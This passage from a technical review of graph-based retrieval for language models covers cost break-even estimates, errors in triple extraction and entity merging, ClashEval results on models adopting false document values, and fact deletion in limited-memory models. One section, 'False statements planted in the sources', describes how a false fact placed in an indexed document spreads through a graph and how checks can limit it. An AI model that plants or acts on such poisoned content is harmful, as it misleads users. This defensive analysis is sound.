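| LightRAG | 59.5% | 39.0% | 28.6% | 54.4% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 64.3% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 60.8% |
| LinearRAG | 66.5% | 63.7% | 37.0% | 63.7% |

LinearRAG's large lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA fits the earlier finding that entity graphs work well on this dataset. On the medical questions, LinearRAG beat plain text retrieval by only two points, and the other graph systems in the table did worse than plain text retrieval. All the systems used a small embedding model, which probably made plain text retrieval look weaker than it would with a current one.

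### When a graph pays for itself

A graph requires more work than plain text before the first question, so whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how many questions people ask. In *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added up the price of every language-model call used to index 20 documents and answer 120 questions about them. Their system, EffiRAG, extracts entities and relations once from each passage, uses them to find passages, and gives the model the original text as well.

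EffiRAG cost $0.408 in total, 57% less than the $0.952 for LightRAG. That saving is relative to another graph system. Plain text retrieval cost only $0.139. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair of answers in both orders and had no consistent preference on some questions:

| Compared with EffiRAG | Total cost | EffiRAG better | Other system better | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | $0.952 | 93 | 7 | 20 |
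| EffiRAG without model extraction | $0.226 | 44 | 26 | 50 |
| Keyword and embedding search | $0.145 | 43 | 21 | 56 |
| Plain text retrieval | $0.139 | 58 | 15 | 47 |

EffiRAG's answers were thus better than those from plain text retrieval more often than they were worse, at about three times the cost. The number of questions needed to justify the extra cost is:

`questions = extra indexing cost ÷ (gain per question × value of a better answer − extra cost per question)`

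Zhang and colleagues don't report indexing and answering separately, but the version without model extraction allows an estimate. It has no language-model cost for indexing, so extraction cost about $0.408 − $0.226 = $0.182. Answering a question with the graph cost about ($0.226 − $0.139) ÷ 120 = $0.00073 more than with plain text retrieval. EffiRAG won 43 more questions than it lost, a net gain of 0.358 per question. If a better answer is worth one cent, the result is:

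`0.182 ÷ (0.358 × 0.01 − 0.00073) ≈ 64 questions`

If a better answer is worth less than about a fifth of a cent, the graph never pays for itself, because each question adds more cost than benefit.

Changes to the documents add to the cost. The collection had 68 passages, so extraction cost about $0.0027 per passage, close to the net benefit of one question ($0.00285). If 1,000 passages changed each week, users would have to ask about 940 questions a week to cover the cost of the updates. This assumes that the system processes only the changed passages. In Microsoft's GraphRAG, a change can also mean rewriting several summaries, so the number would be higher.

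The same reasoning applies to time. In Han and colleagues' test on MultiHop-RAG, GraphRAG took 5,560 seconds to build its index and plain text retrieval took 135. GraphRAG's searches were faster, at 1,249 seconds against 1,724, apparently for the whole question set:

`(5,560 − 135) ÷ (1,724 − 1,249) ≈ 11.4`

The graph would save time overall only after more than eleven runs through the questions. If the documents changed enough to require a full rebuild before then, the time spent building the graph would not be recovered. The actual number of runs needed is probably higher, because GraphRAG also gives the model more text to read for each question.

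Reducing the computation needed for indexing is the surest way to lower these numbers. LinearRAG finds entities with ordinary language-processing software, so its indexing uses no language-model tokens. Indexing 2WikiMultiHopQA took it 250 seconds, compared with 1,147 for HippoRAG 2 and 4,933 for LightRAG. If LinearRAG's gains hold up with stronger embedding models, such a graph could be worthwhile even for a collection that changes often.

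### Few comparisons change any facts

Almost all of these tests use a fixed collection. Unlike Yadav's test of MemStrata, they don't measure stale-fact errors.

The exception is *Beyond Vector Similarity* (Chethan, 2026), a small study from Siemens of an invented aerospace supply chain. Its ready-made graph has 46 nodes and 64 dated links. Two supplier relations have expired. The program leaves them out of the graph it searches, but the old documents that mention them stay in the text collection. A text search can therefore return both a 2023 report naming ShenzenChip as a supplier and a 2024 notice that TechChip has replaced it.

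On the first 11 questions, the graph system was right every time and plain text retrieval never gave a fully correct answer. This is weak evidence about updating, because Chethan wrote separate graph code for each kind of question and also graded the answers. Also, neither system used a language model to write its answers, and a model that read both documents could probably have worked out from the notice that TechChip was the current supplier.

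Most of the questions also tested something else. For example, "Which components have only one supplier?" requires a count over the whole graph, as do some of the questions in CypherBench.

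## Errors between the source text and the model's answer

Many wrong answers come from missing facts, outdated facts or badly written queries, but errors can also occur without any of these. The program that built the graph may have extracted the wrong fact from a sentence or attached a fact to the wrong person. The model may receive a correct triple but answer from what it learned in training instead. It may also keep giving a fact after an operator has deleted the triple from the graph.

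### Extracting the triples

Researchers measure the quality of extraction by precision, the share of extracted triples that are correct, and recall, the share of the facts in the text that the program extracted. *Automated Knowledge Graph Construction using Large Language Models and Sentence Complexity Modelling* (Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) reports both for a pipeline of open models that works out what each pronoun refers to, splits long sentences into simple ones and then extracts triples.

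| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 79.4% | 72.3% |
| REBEL | 66.3% | 59.9% |
| CaRB | 63.7% | 59.5% |
| Wiki-NRE | 59.0% | 58.7% |

Between a fifth and two fifths of the triples were wrong, and the pipeline missed more than a quarter of the facts even on the easiest set. Much of the difficulty seems to come from preparing the text. Annotators judged Mixtral-8x7B to be right 99% of the time on sentences that were already simple. But the best model at matching pronouns and descriptions to the names they refer to scored only about 63 out of 100 on medical abstracts.

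A newer check found far fewer errors. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that 2.4% of 6,014 extracted triples were faulty. Of all the triples, 1.48% gave a relation that was connected to the evidence but not directly stated in it, 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted the relation, for example by swapping cause and effect. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, but the test was also easier because it counted only faulty triples, not facts that the extraction missed.

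Relations are harder to extract correctly than entities. *KGCQual* (2026) found them to be the main weakness of every extraction system it tested. Anuyah and colleagues' pipeline, for example, recorded a Canadian politician's party membership with the relation "is", so a search for party members would miss her. *GraphMERT* (2025) reports that Qwen3-32B, when building a medical graph, chose relations whose names resembled the text but whose meanings didn't fit. It also gave some pairs of entities several relations, most of them invalid. When the model later checked the graph, it rejected many of its own triples, so a second pass can catch some of these errors.

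Many correct triples may also be useless. In *MemGraphRAG* (2026), removing 40% of low-frequency triples raised accuracy from 64.85% to 65.28%. Such pruning is probably safe for questions about a collection's main topics, but it could remove the triple needed to answer a question about who runs a small company.

### One person in two nodes, two people in one

After extraction, the program has to decide which names refer to the same thing, and it can get this wrong in two ways.

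Suppose one document calls the new head of Orla Labs "T. Lind" and another says "Tomas Lind" was born in Norway. If the program keeps a separate node for each name, the path from the company stops at "T. Lind", and the system can't find Norway even though the graph contains the facts it needs.

Suppose the documents also mention a footballer called Tomas Lind, who was born in Malmö. If the program puts both men in one node, the head of Orla Labs has two birthplaces, and a query returns both Norway and Sweden. A rule that allows only one current value per relation would be worse, because the footballer's birthplace would replace the executive's.

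Extracted graphs often split one entity into several nodes. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) show a graph with separate nodes for "LLMs", "LLM", "llms", "Large Language Models" and the Spanish "modelos de lenguaje grandes". They also prove that an extracted graph has no advantage over plain text retrieval unless some nodes are merged, because without merging no path leads from one passage's triples to another's.

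DEG-RAG compares entities by their embeddings and merges the most similar until the number of entities has fallen by 40%. It also uses a model to score each triple for reliability and drops those below 0.2. Across four graph systems and four collections, a model judge rated answers from the cleaned graph better overall in 50% to 58% of comparisons. On two of the collections, merging up to 70% of the entities did not visibly worsen the answers, but more aggressive merging eventually did.

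These results are weak evidence about cases like the two Tomas Linds, because the judge compared answers for qualities such as comprehensiveness and diversity and could easily rate a fluent answer higher even if it mixed up two people. For questions about themes, merging too many nodes is probably less risky than merging too few. For facts about named people, keeping nodes separate is safer, since an operator can merge two nodes later but has to go back to the documents to separate a merged one. Linking likely synonyms, as HippoRAG 2 does, keeps both nodes, but Zheng and colleagues found that it often did worse than merging them.

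### How errors add up along a chain

A multi-hop answer needs every triple on its path to be right. If each triple is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that a chain of n triples is right is:

`pⁿ`

At 90% precision, a three-triple chain such as the one from Orla Labs to Norway is right 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. The measured precisions give a wide range:

| Precision of one triple | Chain of two | Chain of three |
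|---|---|---|
| 97.6% (*A Tale of Two Graphs*) | 95.3% | 93.0% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 72.9% |
| 79.4% (WebNLG) | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| 59.0% (Wiki-NRE) | 34.8% | 20.6% |

A chain of three triples also has two joins, where the object of one triple must be the same node as the subject of the next. If the program gets each join right 95% of the time, the 72.9% falls to about 66%.

Real errors aren't independent. One badly written document can produce many wrong triples, and one bad merge affects every triple at the merged node. When errors cluster like this, more chains contain no errors, so the formula probably somewhat underestimates how often answers are right. A wrong triple can also lead to the right answer by luck.

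### What a triple leaves out

A triple can also mislead when extraction works as intended, because it can't hold the rest of the sentence. For example, the obvious triple for "Tomas Lind will become chief executive of Orla Labs in March if the board approves" is (Orla Labs, chief executive, Tomas Lind), which drops the date and the condition. Negation can be lost too, as in an example from Zhuang and colleagues where "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity" can become (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity).

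One remedy is to store facts in a richer structure. Tang and colleagues point out that an ordinary link joins two things, while many facts have more parts, such as a clinical definition that involves three entities. HyperGraphRAG stores such a fact as a hyperedge, a single link that joins any number of nodes. PropRAG stores whole propositions and searches along paths of them. Both keep more of the source sentence, but a fact with five parts is harder to match and replace than a triple.

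The other remedy is to keep the triple and link it to its source. *TRIAGE* (2026) notes that a model can output the exact words or character positions behind each triple when it extracts it. The link helps only if the source is then read. If a system puts only the triple in the prompt, it will still tell the user that Lind has the job. HippoRAG 2 includes the original passage, so the model can take the "if" into account.

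Source links can also help while the graph is being built. For each new fact, HVM-GraphRAG, a system by He and colleagues, collects the accepted facts that share its subject, and a model decides which of those conflict with it. A model then reads the source passages for the conflicting facts and merges, revises or removes the facts. The system gave the best answers in most of its developers' tests, though that result doesn't isolate the effect of resolving conflicts.

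### When the supplied fact contradicts the weights

A model given a correct fact in its prompt must still use that fact rather than what it learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models do so. It asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, first without a document and then with one containing the answer. Some versions of the document had a false value in place of the correct one.

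The table's first two columns of figures cover cases where the document was right and the model's unaided answer was wrong. The last two cover the reverse.

| Model | Kept its wrong answer | Took the correct value | Kept its correct answer | Took the false value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 90.1% | 58.5% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 88.1% | 43.6% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.4% | 86.0% | 38.8% | 49.0% |
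| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 90.3% | 32.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 84.1% | 23.7% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.1% | 79.3% | 20.8% | 52.9% |

In the remaining cases the models gave some other answer. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date.

The first column is encouraging for a system that relies on updates, because the models rarely kept a wrong answer. But many of those wrong answers were probably guesses. Without a document, GPT-4o answered only 9% of the news questions correctly, and its confidence on these questions was low. The result may not hold for facts a model has read thousands of times, such as the name of a famous chief executive.

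For every 10-point rise in the probability a model gave its own answer, its chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Models were also less likely to accept implausible values. GPT-4o, for example, put the maximum daily dose of one drug at 20 mg, when the correct answer was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg. GPT-4 followed the document less often when the prompt encouraged it to use its own judgment than when the prompt told it to stick strictly to the text.

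The first version of Reason-KE and a test by Poikarayil and colleagues showed that some later small models also failed to apply corrections. The errors in Poikarayil and colleagues' test occurred only when the prompt also contained the obsolete value, so keeping old values out of the prompt may matter more than getting the model to use the new one.

Wu and colleagues also tried to help models choose between their own answer and the document's. Their program compares the probability of the model's answer with and without the document, adjusts for the usually higher scores of answers based on documents, and keeps the more probable answer. With GPT-4o, this lowered the adoption of false values from 61% to about 21%, but raised the rate at which the model kept its own wrong answer from 4% to about 17%. (The published rates are half of these because they average over correct and incorrect documents.)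 The method is poorly suited to a graph used to correct the model, since a genuine update contradicts the weights just as a false statement does.

### False statements planted in the sources

A model that readily accepts supplied facts is vulnerable if someone deliberately puts a false statement in a document that the system will index. In plain text retrieval, the false passage can affect an answer only if it matches the question. In a graph, the statement becomes a triple attached to a node that other facts share. A false birthplace for Lind would affect questions about him, about the head of Orla Labs, and about anything else whose path through the graph includes his node. If the system automatically replaces old values with the newest one, the false triple could also displace the true one.

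ClashEval gives some idea of what happens when such a statement reaches the model, although it used altered documents without a graph. Adding four related documents to the altered one reduced GPT-4o's adoption of false values from 58% to 38%, but also reduced its acceptance of correct values from 90% to 87%. For Claude Opus, adoption of false values fell only from 29% to 24%, while acceptance of correct values fell from 90% to 78%.

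A graph can lose this protection if it passes on a single triple instead of several documents. Conflict checks such as HVM-GraphRAG's could restore some of it if another source contains the true value. A reliability filter like DEG-RAG's should catch absurd claims, but a plausible falsehood would probably pass, and Zheng and colleagues did not test the filter on planted claims. Source links let an operator find and remove everything that came from a bad document once the document is discovered.

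### Deleting a fact from the graph and from the weights

Deleting a triple from the graph leaves the model's weights unchanged, and removing the fact from the weights is much harder. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several reasons. Removing a fact often leaves the facts that follow from it, and removing a fact in one language may leave it available in another. Compressing a model to run on less hardware can bring the removed knowledge back. Current methods also don't handle a long series of removal requests.

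### Models trained to look facts up

A more radical approach is to stop the model from memorising such facts in the first place. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Later papers call these models limited memory language models.

The method changes the training text. GPT-4o marked the specific facts in 1,000 documents, and the researchers used these examples to train a smaller model that marked about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact became a database lookup followed by its value:

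```
Napoleon was born on lookup(Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769
```

The lookups produced a database of 54.6 million triples. During training, the model learned to predict the ordinary words and the lookups, but not the values that came back:

`loss = −Σ log p(token), over all tokens except the returned values`

Training therefore doesn't directly reward the model for memorising Napoleon's birthday, only for looking it up at the right point. When the model later produces a lookup while writing text, the program finds the database entry whose entity and relation are most similar to those in the lookup and inserts its value, and the model continues from there.

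Zhao and colleagues compared a 382-million-parameter model of this kind with a standard one trained on the same text. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, and T-REx tests whether a model can fill in the missing fact in a statement.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0 | 52.0% |
| With lookups | 31.9 | 58.1% |
| Trained with lookups, database turned off | 12.8 | 38.5% |

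Llama 2 7B, about eighteen times larger, scored 34.0 on FactScore. In a separate comparison with a smaller model, plain text retrieval scored lower than lookups on biographies (20.1 against 23.9) but much higher on T-REx (75.8% against 58.7%), perhaps because full passages cover more facts than triples do.

Deletion worked well in the researchers' own test, which used invented author profiles. After they removed 5% of the profiles from the database, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model from one that had never seen them, and its other abilities were unaffected. NPO, a leading method for removing facts from the weights, made the model worse at other tasks.

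The approach requires training a model from scratch, so an operator can't apply it to an existing one. The lookups take extra tokens, fuzzy matching can return the wrong entry, and triples cover only some kinds of knowledge. All the models were also tiny by current standards.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the restriction to triples by storing short pieces of text in the database. The model searches the database with a vector from its own last layer instead of writing out an entity and a relation. At 360 million parameters, it answered 46.5% of PopQA's questions about lesser-known entities, compared with 26.6% for a version with triples and 16.2% for a standard model. Most of its remaining errors came from retrieving the wrong fact, and it rarely misused a correct one. However, the vectors tie the database to one model, and adapting the database after further training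 is still an open problem.

Feldman and colleagues emphasize that their model's PopQA accuracy fell from 46.5% to 13.5% when the database was turned off, and conclude that the facts had moved out of the weights. The drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the standard model scored only 16.2%, so a model of this size stores few of these facts in its weights anyway. The T-REx results are more convincing, since their model scored 27.4% without its database and the standard model scored 46.3%. Some of that 27.4% may come from knowledge still in the weights, although a model can also guess some of the answers from context.

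### What survives a deletion

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) checked where a deleted fact might survive, using Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-parameter model. In each of 12,228 tests, they deleted a fact and every version of it under other names, then asked the model for it twice, once with lookups working and once with them disabled.

With lookups disabled, the model gave the deleted fact only 0.11% of the time, so it seldom falls back on memory by itself. The result is weaker evidence that the fact is absent from the weights, because a failed lookup returns "unknown" and the model has learned to rely on whatever a lookup returns. A determined attempt to extract the fact might succeed more often.

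With lookups working, much more came back, and the amount depended on what else was in the database:

| Database | Deleted facts still given |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' original | 0.7% |
| Small, with one entry per fact | 3.7% |
| Small, with facts stored under other names | 6.2% |
| Small, with similar facts that have different answers | 7.2% |
| Small, with differently worded facts that have the same answer | 13.6% |

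In one case from the last row, Raeesi and Roed deleted (United States, capital, Washington, D.C.). The lookup then found (Government of United States, seat of government, Washington, D.C.), and the model still answered Washington, D.C. The model had answered only about 33% of these questions correctly before the deletions, so it still gave roughly two fifths of its correct answers afterward. The lookup could also return a similar fact with a different answer. After the same deletion, it could return the country's largest city, and the model gave New York City as the capital.

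The program was set to return the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the lookup, which probably made both problems worse. With a stricter setting, it would return nothing in those cases, but it would also miss some correct entries with unusual wording.

Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting everything within a certain similarity of the target, or storing each fact once and making its other names point to that record. They tested neither. The first could easily delete true facts, since facts about the capital and the largest city are very similar. The second depends on recognising that two entries express the same fact, so a duplicate the program missed when building the graph may remain after the deletion.
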